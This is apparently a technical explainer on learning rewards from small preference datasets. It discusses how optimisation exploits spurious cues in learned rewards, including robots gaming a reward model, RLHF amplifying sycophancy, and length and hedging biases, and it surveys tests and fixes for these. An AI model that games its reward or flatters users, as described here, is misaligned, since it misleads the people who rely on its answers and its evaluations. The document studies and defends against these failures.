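| Feeding | 780 | 89% | 6% | 99% |
| Feeding | 7,140 | 96% | 44% | 99% |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 780 | 87% | 0% | 97% |
| Scratching | 7,140 | 92% | 0% | 97% |
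| Scratching | 52,326 | 93% | 1% | 97% |

A bad result could also mean that reinforcement learning had failed to maximise a good reward. Tien and colleagues ruled this out by using the learned reward to score two robots, one trained on it and one trained on the true reward. If reinforcement learning had failed, the first robot would have scored lower, but it scored higher in every row of the table. In the feeding task with 52,326 pairs, the first robot scored 277 on the learned reward and the second scored 124, while their true rewards were −27 and 129.

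The feeding robot tried to move its spoon past the person's mouth and behind the head. The true reward depends on the absolute distance between spoon and mouth, but the learned reward used the signed difference. If d is the spoon's position relative to the mouth, negative in front and positive behind, the true reward is −|d| and the learned reward is d. Both are −10 when the spoon is 10 centimetres in front of the mouth, but 10 centimetres behind it, the true reward is −10 and the learned reward is +10. In nearly all the recordings the spoon approached from the front, so the labels did little to distinguish the two rewards.

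The Reacher arm folded up and spun. In the recordings, fast rotation correlated very weakly with high true reward, so the learned reward gave rotation speed a small positive weight. The arm spun so fast that, even with this small weight, it got more learned reward from spinning than from reaching the target. The same learned reward correctly ranked a recording of an arm that was only folded below one of an arm that reached the target.

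Rotation speed, the joint angles and the target's coordinates are among the inputs that have no influence on Reacher's true reward. When Tien and colleagues removed all these distractors, performance improved drastically at both dataset sizes they compared, but test accuracy improved only slightly. With 7,140 pairs, performance declined almost linearly as the number of distractors grew. Across the experiments, accuracy predicted behaviour poorly. One reward with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse results than another trained on less data, which had 98.5%.

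Removing distractors did not help the feeding robot, because its main error concerned a relevant feature. In one comparison, hiding a relevant feature (the food) from the reward model cut the robot's success rate from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so observing it mattered for learning the reward but hardly at all for performing the task. An embedding that leaves out part of an evaluator's taste could cause the same kind of failure.

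The 52,326 labels contained no mistakes, so together they amount to a ranking of 324 recordings, which roughly 2,240 well-chosen comparisons could establish. By the same calculation, the 780 pairs contain no more information than 159 yes-or-no answers. All the recordings came from an expert with random actions mixed in, so more pairs of this kind refine the ranking of familiar behaviour but rarely show a fast-spinning arm or a spoon behind someone's head.

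HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, was the one exception. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was directly available to the reward model. With 780 pairs, the learned reward still scored the worse robot higher. With 7,140 it scored the two robots about equally, and with 52,326 it scored the better one clearly higher. The robot trained on the largest set still succeeded only 33% of the time, but here the check suggests that reinforcement learning was at fault. More labels can therefore correct a reward if the intended feature is simple and varies across the recordings.

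Tien and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they trained a second network to recognise behaviour unlike the recordings, and penalised such behaviour in the reward. No penalty strength they tried helped, and the robot seems to have exploited the second network's errors as well. Second, they collected ten recordings of the current robot in each of 50 rounds, labelled them by comparison with each other and with the old ones, and continued training. The reward's test error was very low afterwards, but the robot still performed badly. The experiment was preliminary, but it is a reason not to rely on fresh judgments alone, as HERO's evaluators largely do.

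### The same failure with 300 labels

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) uses a small feedback set. An agent moves around a grid, and the evaluator, again a program, judges it by whether it reaches a goal square. In some tasks the agent also carries a glass of water, which ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, still water predicts success, so an agent that learns to value still water can stop anywhere instead of going to the goal.

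The experiments used 300 labels for the easier tasks and 600 for the harder ones. Results differed greatly from run to run because some reward models learned the goal and others learned the cue. The ordinary method failed in six of 25 runs. A method that chose informative recordings and ranked them failed twice, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

More labels did help here. On the task used to compare label counts, some runs of the ordinary method still failed with 900 pairs, and its results became about as consistent as the ranking method's only with 1,500. Still water, unlike the signed distance in the feeding task, sometimes occurred in the wrong place, so additional recordings could contradict that cue. With a few hundred labels, the spread between runs is itself a practical problem, since one good result may be luck.

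### How much pressure the labels can support

If labels are few, it makes sense to optimise less. Aouad and colleagues (September 2026) worked out how much less, in a simplified model with three quantities:

- M is the number of comparisons.
- K is the KL divergence that the tuned generator may reach, in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.
- p is the share of all possible responses that could answer a given prompt.

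Every response has a true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Nobody observes these rewards, but the comparisons reveal which of two responses has the higher one. The gain in average true reward over the original generator is then at most

σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

So the gain grows at best with the square root of K or of the logarithm of M, whichever is smaller.

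The first half of the proof bounds the increase in average reward in terms of K. The original generator picks responses without regard to their rewards, so the reward of its pick is normally distributed. By a standard inequality, moving K nats away from such a distribution raises the average by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

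For the second half, M comparisons contain at most 2M different responses, and on average no more than 2pM of them could answer the new prompt. The data give no information about any other response, so the best guess for it is the overall average. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected maximum of about 2pM normal draws. The same kind of inequality, with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of K, bounds that maximum by σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

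Setting the two limits equal gives the largest K that the data can support. With p = 0.01 and 300 comparisons, 2pM is 6 and K is ln 7, or about 1.9 nats, which corresponds to best-of-18. With 300,000 comparisons, K is 8.7 nats, or roughly best-of-16,000. A thousand times as many labels only about doubles the ceiling on the gain, from 2.0σ to 4.2σ. Beyond this K, more optimization pressure can still raise the learned reward but not the ceiling.

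These numbers depend heavily on p, which Aouad and colleagues describe as a stylised measure of how well preference data carry over from one prompt to another. There is no value of p to look up for a real task. With 300 comparisons, the suggested stopping point would be about best-of-3 if p = 0.001 and about best-of-165 if p = 0.1. If all the labels concern the one prompt where the reward will be used, as in HERO, p might be close to 1, and much stronger optimisation would be acceptable under the model.

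The formula also gives only an upper bound. Aouad and colleagues prove that some method comes within a constant factor of it, but only if p√(2M) is at least 4. With p = 0.01, this requires at least 80,000 comparisons. With 300 comparisons, p would have to be at least 0.16. So in the example, 300 comparisons may support less than 1.9 nats.

In a test of the law, a reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the evaluator, and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on its choices. Each prompt had 300 pairs of answers, and the number of prompts rose from 2 to 1,000, giving 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each trained model was then used for best-of-N selection on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and the highest true gain at any N was recorded.

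For the smallest reward model, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The gain clearly grows very slowly with the number of labels, but for this model the first two fits are too close to tell apart. For the two larger models, the tests favoured √(ln M). The pattern also held with idealised reinforcement learning in place of best-of-N, and when random errors changed about a third of the labels.

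There is little evidence on small feedback sets. The smallest training set, with 600 comparisons, covered only two prompts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more labels from that of more varied prompts. The fit also doesn't estimate p. The researchers found each peak by consulting the true evaluator at every N. Someone with 300 labels can do this only by judging the optimised outputs as well, a test described in a later section.

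### From a slight preference to sycophancy

Optimisation can also magnify a cue by making it more common, without pushing it to an extreme. The best-studied case is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces it from the labels to the tuned generator.

Suppose a user states a false belief in a prompt, and each possible answer either agrees with the user or corrects them. Let m₁ be the average of the tuning weight e^(r/β) over the original generator's agreeing answers, and m₀ its average over the correcting ones. Tuning multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, so agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ > m₀.

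Suppose the original generator agrees 30% of the time, and the evaluator picks the agreeing answer in 55% of mixed pairs, whichever two answers they contain. The Bradley–Terry reward then gives agreement an advantage of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20 points. With this same slight preference, the tuned generator agrees 39% of the time when β = 0.5, 76% when β = 0.1, and 96% when β = 0.05.

In general, the advantage is the log-odds that the agreeing answer wins, averaged over mixed pairs, so it can favour one kind of answer even when the other wins most comparisons. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine tenths of the pairs, but only 1% of the time in the rest, where the agreement is outrageous. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction.

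Average scores determine whether a cue becomes more or less common only under weak pressure. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of correcting answers score 0 and the remaining 1%, which are brilliant, score 3. Weak pressure makes agreement more common. Stronger pressure favors the brilliant corrections, and once β falls below about 0.44, agreement is rarer than it was before optimization. The effect of a reward under weak pressure may therefore reverse under strong pressure.

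Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models favour agreement. For each of several thousand prompts containing a misconception or a challenge to a correct answer, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with the models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When they then applied best-of-N to another generator's answers, sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the rest.

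The theory predicts this split, but the size of the first effect is uncertain. Different instructions produced the two groups of answers, so the agreeing ones may also have sounded warmer or more confident, and the reward models may have favoured that tone. The study didn't examine the labels behind these reward models, so it doesn't show that human bias caused them to favour the agreeing answers.

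The theory assumes unlimited labels, but in a small feedback set, chance alone can produce the tilt. An evaluator with no preference for agreement will still pick the agreeing answer in at least 55 of 100 mixed pairs about 18% of the time. Optimisation then amplifies this chance tilt just as it would a real bias.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the answers, because people tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs. They did not test this. If they are right, rewards fitted to one person's judgments are especially prone to the bias, since that person often writes the prompts too.

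## Testing for a suspected cue and removing it

A reward that relies on a spurious cue can still have very high held-out accuracy, which most people check before they optimise against a reward.

### Why held-out accuracy misses a shortcut

Held-out accuracy catches chance correlations, because they mostly disappear in the held-out pairs. But if the cue came from the candidates or the evaluator's judgment, the held-out pairs contain the same correlation, so relying on the cue raises held-out accuracy. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* describes this failure as a gap between the reward model's accuracy when spurious features correlate with the labels and its much lower accuracy when they no longer do.

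Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, measured this gap for reward models that score answers to questions about images. They trained one model on each of three preference datasets, all with thousands of pairs, and tested each model on pairs from all three that weren't used in training. Average accuracy was 91.4% on the dataset a model was trained on and 68.1% on the other two. The model trained on POVID scored 100% on POVID and 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing, on one of the others. All three datasets aim to reward faithful and helpful answers, so a model that had learned those qualities should have done better on the other two.

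Someone with a single small feedback set has no second source to test on, but can still split the held-out pairs by whether the suspected cue agrees with the label. Suppose the preferred output has more of the cue in 48 of 60 held-out pairs, and the reward model ranks 46 of those correctly but only 3 of the other 12. Overall accuracy is 82%, but accuracy is only 25% on the pairs where the cue disagrees with the label.

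Label noise can produce the same pattern. Suppose the cue agrees with the evaluator's real preference in 90% of pairs, and the evaluator mislabels 20% of pairs at random. The cue then contradicts 26% of the labels. Of those labels, 69% are mistakes, so a perfect reward model would match only 31% of them.

### Counterfactual pairs

Counterfactual pairs, in which only the cue differs, avoid this problem. The reward model scores both versions of each output. Making these versions requires specifying the cue and having a reliable way to edit it.

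Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five cues in chatbot answers: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to exaggerate the cue, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites, so both versions carried traces of GPT-4o's editing. They made 100 pairs per cue and collected three human judgments on each pair.

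The paper reports *skew*, the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the version with more of the cue, and *miscalibration*, the share in which it disagrees with the human majority.

The four reward models were all trained on a collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. On average, they preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. They preferred the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. Both models and people strongly favoured lists, and they disagreed on only 12.6% of those pairs. The average miscalibration over all five cues was 39.4%.

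The sycophancy pairs show why both measures are useful. Reward models and people chose the more agreeable answer at similar rates, but they disagreed on 40.6% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from two unrelated series of coin flips.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how the difference in each cue between two answers correlated with which answer was preferred. The average correlation was −0.12 for human labels and +0.36 for the reward models' choices, so the models tended to favour features that people slightly disliked. The training data may explain some of this. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer contained a list, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it won 54.4%. Jargon often comes with expertise in ordinary answers, but the edited pairs separate the two, and in those pairs people mostly preferred the plain version.

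The human verdicts on individual pairs are noisy. For length, the judges' agreement score was 71.9%, where a unanimous vote counts as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Coin flips between the two answers would give 75%, though judges could also answer "tie", which may have lowered the score. Some edits also changed the content of the answer, so a preference between versions can partly reflect content. In one example, the longer answer about exercise adds advice on how long to jog, and a vague answer leaves out details almost by definition.

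The number of pairs the test needs depends on how strong a preference one wants to detect. Suppose the reward prefers the version with the cue 60% of the time, and a reward that ignored the cue would split evenly. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level,

n = ((1.96 × 0.50 + 0.84 × 0.49) / 0.10)² ≈ 194 pairs

With 100 pairs, the test would detect this preference only about half the time. A 70% preference needs about 47 pairs. If the score gaps are roughly normally distributed, testing their average instead of counting wins reduces the number of pairs needed for the weaker preference from 194 to about 122.

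The average gap is also useful because skew measures how consistently a reward favors a cue, not how strongly. A reward that adds a hundredth of a point to every bluer picture has a skew of 100%, but this is usually harmless unless the generator can make pictures extremely blue.

Testing whether a cue moves the score requires no new human labels, since a program can edit the outputs and the reward model scores them. An evaluator with 300 labels can test several suspected cues this way in an afternoon. Measuring miscalibration does require the evaluator's verdicts, because only the evaluator can say whether the longer version is better. A hundred verdicts are enough to estimate a rate of 40% to within about ten percentage points. Collecting them adds a third to the labeling in a 300-label project, so it makes sense to test the scores first and collect verdicts only for cues that move them.

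Passing the test shows that this edit does not change the score on outputs like the ones tested. It gives little evidence about extreme versions of the cue that only an optimised generator would produce, such as the all-blue picture from the previous section. Adding some exaggerated edits to the test partly covers that case.

### Hiding part of the input

Another test hides part of the input that the reward model should need, such as the prompt or the image, and checks whether the model stays accurate. If it can still pick the better answer without the question, it may be relying on features that good answers usually have. The test reuses existing labels and doesn't require anyone to name a cue in advance, but someone must decide which part of the input should matter.

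Li and colleagues hid the images from their reward models, leaving only the question and the two answers. The table gives accuracy on unused pairs from the training source.

| Image available | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training and testing | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| In training only | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| Never | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

Hiding the image made little difference, even though the questions were about the image. The reason is fairly clear in POVID, where the rejected answers are good answers with false details inserted, often ones unrelated to the question. A model could reject any answer with a stray description without checking it against the image. Length explains only a little of the result, since the text-only models stayed highly accurate when the researchers balanced the length of preferred and rejected answers.

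The researchers then split the pairs from other sources by whether a text-only model ranked them correctly. The ordinary model, which saw the images, was on average 39.5 percentage points more accurate on the pairs the text-only model got right. This suggests that it had learned similar shortcuts, but part of the gap would appear even if it hadn't, because both models tend to get mislabelled and difficult pairs wrong.

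Whether high accuracy without the prompt is a fault depends on what the reward is meant to capture. An evaluator who likes snowy mountains can recognise them without reading the prompt, so a reward model of that preference should also be accurate without it. For a reward meant to capture factual accuracy, the same result would be alarming. One way to set the standard is to have the evaluator rejudge a few dozen pairs with the prompt hidden and measure how often the new judgments match the originals.

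A sharp fall in accuracy after removing the prompt does not rule out a spurious cue either. A reward can detect sycophancy only by comparing the answer with the prompt, so a reward that favours sycophancy would also lose accuracy without the prompt and pass the test.

### Adding edited pairs to the training set

Once a test has confirmed a cue, the edited outputs can also help remove it. In *counterfactual data augmentation*, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer showed the cue, had GPT-4o add the cue to the rejected answer, and kept the original label. The new pairs teach the reward model that adding the cue doesn't make a worse answer the better one. The team trained the four existing reward models further on these pairs, separately for each cue. The table gives the change in miscalibration, in percentage points.

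| Cue | Edited pairs | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 1,000 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | 750 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | 1,000 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | 500 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | 750 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from chance. The intervals are probably somewhat too wide, because they treat the two measurements as independent although both used the same test pairs. Overall accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed.

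The rise for structure suggests a flaw in the method. Every edited pair puts the cue on the losing side, which teaches the model that the cue is bad rather than irrelevant. People liked the lists, and the reward model had matched that preference fairly well before the extra training.

The number of edited pairs determines the size of the correction. Suppose that in 100 of the original pairs exactly one output has bullet points, and that output wins 60 times. Adding 20 pairs in which the output with bullet points loses gives such outputs 60 wins and 60 losses. Adding 100 gives them 60 wins and 140 losses, so a model that had favoured bullet points would probably start to penalise them. Adding the cue to preferred and rejected outputs equally often avoids this overcorrection, as does training on ties.

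The edited pairs may also introduce a new cue. GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected answers, so any trace of its editing predicts that an answer was rejected. The counterfactual test would not detect this cue because GPT-4o rewrote both versions in that test. Running the preferred answer through a neutral rewrite too would put the traces in both answers.

### Removing a direction from the embedding

Fein and colleagues remove a cue without any retraining, by a method they call *mechanistic reward shaping*. They collect the reward model's final embeddings for texts with the cue and for matching texts without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction p, known as a probe. Before the linear head computes a score, they subtract the part of each embedding h that lies along p:

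h′ = h − α(p·h)p

Setting α = 1 removes the component along p completely. For a linear head with weights w, this is equivalent to replacing w with w − (w·p)p.

Removing p works as intended only if p captures the cue and nothing else. Take the head from the first section, with a weight of 1 on vividness and 0.5 on length. If p is pure length, (0, 1), the new weights are (1, 0), as intended. But suppose the longer texts used to build the probe were also more vivid, so that p = (0.6, 0.8). Then w·p = 1 and the new weights are (0.4, −0.3), so the head gives vividness less than half its original weight and now penalises length.

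Fein and colleagues tested the method on length with maths problems that each had three answers: a concise correct answer, a verbose correct one about 2.8 times as long, and an incorrect one. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct answer to the incorrect one, before and after removal.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
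| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama, 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama, 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa seemed to identify correct answers only when they were long, and its accuracy fell to about chance without that cue. The four newer models penalised verbosity, probably because their developers had tried to remove a preference for length. The method moved both kinds of model towards treating long and short answers equally.

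Removing the cue also worked for hedging. Before the removal, putting "I'm not entirely sure" in front of a correct answer lowered accuracy by 9 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. Afterwards, the effect was within four points of zero. Results for answer position were mixed.

The method did not work well for sycophancy. On one benchmark, removing the direction for agreement cut the rate at which the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Qwen followed a user's wrong suggestion from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, the rate at which it accepted a correct suggestion also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The model apparently represents good and bad agreement in much the same way, so a single direction can't separate them. A preference for the writing style of particular language models also looked too complex for this approach.

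The probes need contrasting texts but no preference labels, so they suit an evaluator with few labels. Most came from about 500 questions each. However, the five reward models were trained on far larger datasets. If someone refits a head to 300 labels after removing the direction, the head may recover the cue from what remains. For the smallest Skywork model, a classifier could still partly tell verbose from concise answers after the removal, with an AUROC of 0.77 (0.5 is guessing).

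Fein and colleagues also fitted the length probe to answers to 293 prompts and used the corrected rewards to pick the best of 64 answers. According to a judge that adjusts for length, these picks beat the uncorrected reward's picks for four of the five models. For AllenAI-Llama, the corrected picks won only 46.2% of comparisons, although the correction had brought the correlation between reward and length close to zero.

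### Changing the training objective

Training can also discourage a cue from the start. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* does this for several named cues at once with a method called PRISM. It changes the loss for each pair to

−ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − λK)

where K is close to 1 if the two outputs are alike on the named cues and close to 0 if they differ greatly. A pair of similar outputs therefore needs a wider score gap before the loss becomes small. For a gap of 1 and λ = 1, the strength of the pull is 0.27 when K = 0 and 0.50 when K = 1. Training thus concentrates on the pairs that the cues cannot explain.

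PRISM adds a penalty on the squared correlation between the reward and each cue within a training batch. According to the paper, the full method improves accuracy on data from other sources and reduces reliance on shortcuts in the tuned generator.

The correlation penalty can overcorrect if the cue is correlated with quality. Suppose length and quality have a correlation of 0.5, and both have unit variance. The penalty would then apply to a reward that equals quality exactly. It would not apply to the reward "quality minus 0.5 × length", which is uncorrelated with length but gives the longer of two equally good answers a lower score.

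*Dynamic counterfactual reweighting* uses edits to decide how much each training pair should count. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, apply fixed rules that neutralise formatting, wordiness, tone and stock phrases in the preferred answer. During training, they measure how far the edits move the score gap between the two answers. The pair's sensitivity s is the average size of this movement plus a penalty for edits that reverse the ranking, and its weight in the loss is

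max(0.1, 1 − s)

A pair whose gap moves by 0.4 without a reversal gets a weight of 0.6. The edited answers never become training examples themselves.

The researchers trained two Qwen3 reward models on HelpSteer3, a general-purpose dataset of about 40,000 human preferences. Overall accuracy on the RM-Bench benchmark rose from 69.0% to 73.1% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 72.2% to 74.2% for the 8-billion-parameter model. On the hardest part of the benchmark, where surface style works against the better answer, the smaller model improved from 41.3% to 50.0%. Guessing also gives 50%, so the method stopped style from misleading the model but didn't enable it to pick the better answer.

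When Liu and colleagues calculated the sensitivities only once, before training, overall accuracy fell to 66.4%, lower than with ordinary training. An untrained reward model has not yet learned any shortcuts, so how the edits change its scores doesn't show which pairs will cause problems.

If half of 300 pairs drop to a weight of 0.1, the set carries about as much information as 180 equally weighted pairs, so chance correlations grow. A pair's sensitivity depends on the scale of the scores. A large head that fits 300 pairs perfectly keeps widening its score gaps as training continues, so eventually nearly every pair could look sensitive.

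Li and colleagues give more weight to pairs that a text-only model gets wrong. This raised their average accuracy on other sources from 68.1% to 78.5%. It would be riskier with a few hundred noisy labels, because most of the labels that contradict a cue can be mistakes.

### When removing one cue brings out another

All these fixes target cues that somebody has identified, and fixing those cues may make something else worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning, using a Skywork reward model trained on 26 million pairs. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer, and did four runs each with λ set to 0, 4 and 8.

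| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The penalty worked as intended on length, but the model also became more confident and much less accurate on open questions. Its multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the untuned model's level, so the penalty must have caused the shift. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*, in which a fix for one cue shifts another spurious cue without improving true quality. If quality falls without such a shift, they call it *overcorrection*.

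The length penalty may have made the answers more confident by discouraging hedges, which take up words. Fein and colleagues found that this reward model already scored hedged answers lower. However, the experiment does not show that the extra confidence caused the lost accuracy, because shorter answers also leave less room to reason. Shortening the answers by some other means, such as an instruction, would help separate the two explanations.

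The theory shows when to expect such a result. Suppose the features of the original generator's outputs are normally distributed with unit variance and an average of zero, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal tuned generator shifts each feature's average by

(sum over all features of weight × correlation with this feature) / β

Removing the reward for length therefore changes another feature's average by −(weight on length) × (that feature's correlation with length) / β. Suppose the reward gives length, confidence and quality a weight of 1 each, and β = 1. Suppose also that in the original outputs, length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence and +0.5 with quality, and confidence and quality are unrelated.

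| Tuned generator's average | Length | Confidence | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removing length | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| After removing length | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Removing the reward for length did not change the weight on confidence, but it exposed an existing bias toward confident answers. The length reward had offset this bias because longer answers hedge more. Quality fell because longer answers were also better.

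In this model, substitution therefore occurs only if the removed cue correlates with another spurious cue in the generator's own outputs and does not correlate negatively with quality. If longer answers had been worse, for example, removing length would have improved quality. The shifts grow as β falls, so they may be too small to notice under weak optimisation. None of these conditions involves the number of labels, so the mechanism should also apply to a reward fitted to 300 judgments, although nobody has tested this.

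Cues correlate with each other in practice. Eight language models wrote 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and the answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the tuning experiment.

Lamparth and colleagues then prove that no score on a fixed set of test outputs can rule out substitution. They construct four original generators that differ only in how their features correlate, and keep the reward, the fix, the true quality and the test outputs the same. Every score on the test set is therefore identical, but after tuning, the fix succeeds cleanly for the first generator, improves quality but shifts another cue for the second, causes substitution for the third and overcorrects for the fourth.

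The proof assumes that the test outputs don't come from the generator, but with a small feedback set they often do. One can then weight each output by e^(r/β) to estimate what the tuned generator would produce, but this works only if tuning changes the generator slightly. If the rewards are normally distributed, reweighting 300 outputs leaves an effective sample size of about 110 for a KL divergence of 0.5 nats, and only about five for 2 nats.

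Scores on a fixed set of answers can mislead about whether a correction worked. One published correction estimates the effect of length across all prompts and subtracts it. Across five reward models, it lowered the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But an optimiser compares answers to the same prompt, and on maths questions the correlation within prompts grew for four of the five models. For one of them, accuracy with best-of-64 selection fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on removing such biases and found that none reported enough to establish a clean success.

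Their remedy is to optimise briefly with the reward before and after the fix and compare the results. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy as well as true quality, and repeating the comparison with a second generator. If quality falls, removing only part of the cue shows whether the fix went too far. If partial removal doesn't help at any fraction, the cue probably carried information about quality.

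For an evaluator with a few hundred labels, best-of-16 selection is an easier version of this check. A program can measure the length of the selected responses, and a language model can rate their hedging and agreement, but the evaluator still has to judge their quality. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 60–40 preference, the evaluator would have to compare about 194 pairs without knowing which reward was used to select each response. Fewer comparisons would be enough to detect a large loss of quality. If the check finds no problem, that result applies only to the features that someone thought to measure.

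## Finding cues nobody suspected

The tests in the previous section start from a list of suspected cues, which would probably have missed the goblins that OpenAI's reward for playfulness favoured. Without a list, an engineer can leave pairs out of training, compare several rewards, have a language model describe what predicts the labels or the scores, or optimise against the reward on a small scale. With only a few hundred labels, it matters a lot whether a search needs more labels or only more scores, because a frozen reward can score as many new outputs as the generator can produce without any more work from the evaluator.

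### Leaving pairs out of training

A reward may rank a pair correctly because the other labels taught it the evaluator's taste, or only because it trained on that very pair. *Counterfactual memorisation* measures the difference. It is the average probability that the reward gives to the evaluator's choice after training with the pair, minus the average after training without it:

CM = E[p | trained with the pair] − E[p | trained without the pair]

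If the two averages are 0.95 and 0.90, CM is 0.05, and the other labels were nearly enough to predict the choice. If they are 0.95 and 0.30, CM is 0.65, and the other labels predicted the wrong choice. Pairs of the second kind can show where a cue conflicts with the evaluator's judgment.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this on two collections of human choices between chatbot answers, PRISM (about 58,000 pairs) and part of Community Alignment (about 137,000 pairs). For each collection, they trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on each of 25 overlapping subsets. Every pair was in 20 subsets and missing from five, and all of one user's pairs stayed together. They then used a second, small network to predict the results from 84 properties of the answers and from the datasets' records about users and models.

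The reward models mostly memorised easy pairs. The more strongly a user preferred one answer, the higher the probability the models gave that choice after training on it, but preference strength made little difference for pairs they had not seen. For PRISM, this may be partly because the training objective used preference strength. The objective for Community Alignment did not, yet an estimate of preference strength was still the best predictor of memorisation.

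In PRISM, the best predictor of memorisation was which of 21 language models had written each answer. The reward models were not given the language models' names, so they must have learned patterns in each one's answers. When a user preferred an answer from a generally unpopular model, the reward models often got the pair wrong unless they had been trained on it. Curci and colleagues warned about this kind of cue, and here it appeared in human labels.

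On Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with no more than secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment. They conclude that the models memorised a trace of how the dataset was collected. But the second wave consisted almost entirely of such users, so the data can't separate the effect of recruitment from that of education.

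The reward models tended to get a pair right without having trained on it when the preferred answer was longer or more complex, but they had to memorise pairs where it was shorter. In the most heavily memorised PRISM pairs, the preferred answer was sometimes a single word. Refusals followed the same pattern. Only five runs left out each pair, so the individual estimates are noisy, but a smaller repeat with a 3-billion-parameter model led to the same conclusions.

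For a linear head on 300 labels, nobody needs 25 training runs. Suppose the head aims for a gap of 1 between the preferred and the rejected output in every pair, with squared error in place of the Bradley–Terry loss and a fixed ridge penalty. Let g be the fitted gap for one pair, and let h be the amount by which g would rise if the target for that pair alone rose by 1. A head trained on the other 299 pairs would then give this pair a gap of exactly

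(g − h) / (1 − h)

Suppose two pairs both have a fitted gap of 0.5. If h is 0.2 for the first, its gap without training on it is 0.38, so the other labels support the evaluator's choice. If h is 0.6 for the second, its gap without training on it is −0.25, so the head ranks that pair correctly only because it trained on it. A single fit gives these numbers for all 300 pairs. When several pairs share a prompt or come from one sitting, leaving out the whole group and refitting is better, as Verhoeven and colleagues did with users. This takes seconds. If a head trained on the other labels predicts a sitting badly, the evaluator may have judged differently that day.

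The evaluator can then compare the 30 pairs with the lowest gaps to the 30 with the highest. If the head relies on snow, the evaluator will have chosen the snowy picture in most of the high pairs and the snowless one in most of the low pairs. Mislabelled pairs also have low gaps, so the evaluator should rejudge the low pairs before making the comparison.

This takes about 30 judgments, but it can't find a cue that matches every label. Retraining on random subsets of the labels doesn't separate coincidences from real preferences either. If an irrelevant feature happens to have a correlation of 0.22 with 300 labels, its correlation in random subsets of 240 will nearly always lie between 0.16 and 0.28, so it would look like a stable pattern no matter how many times one resampled.

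### Comparing several rewards

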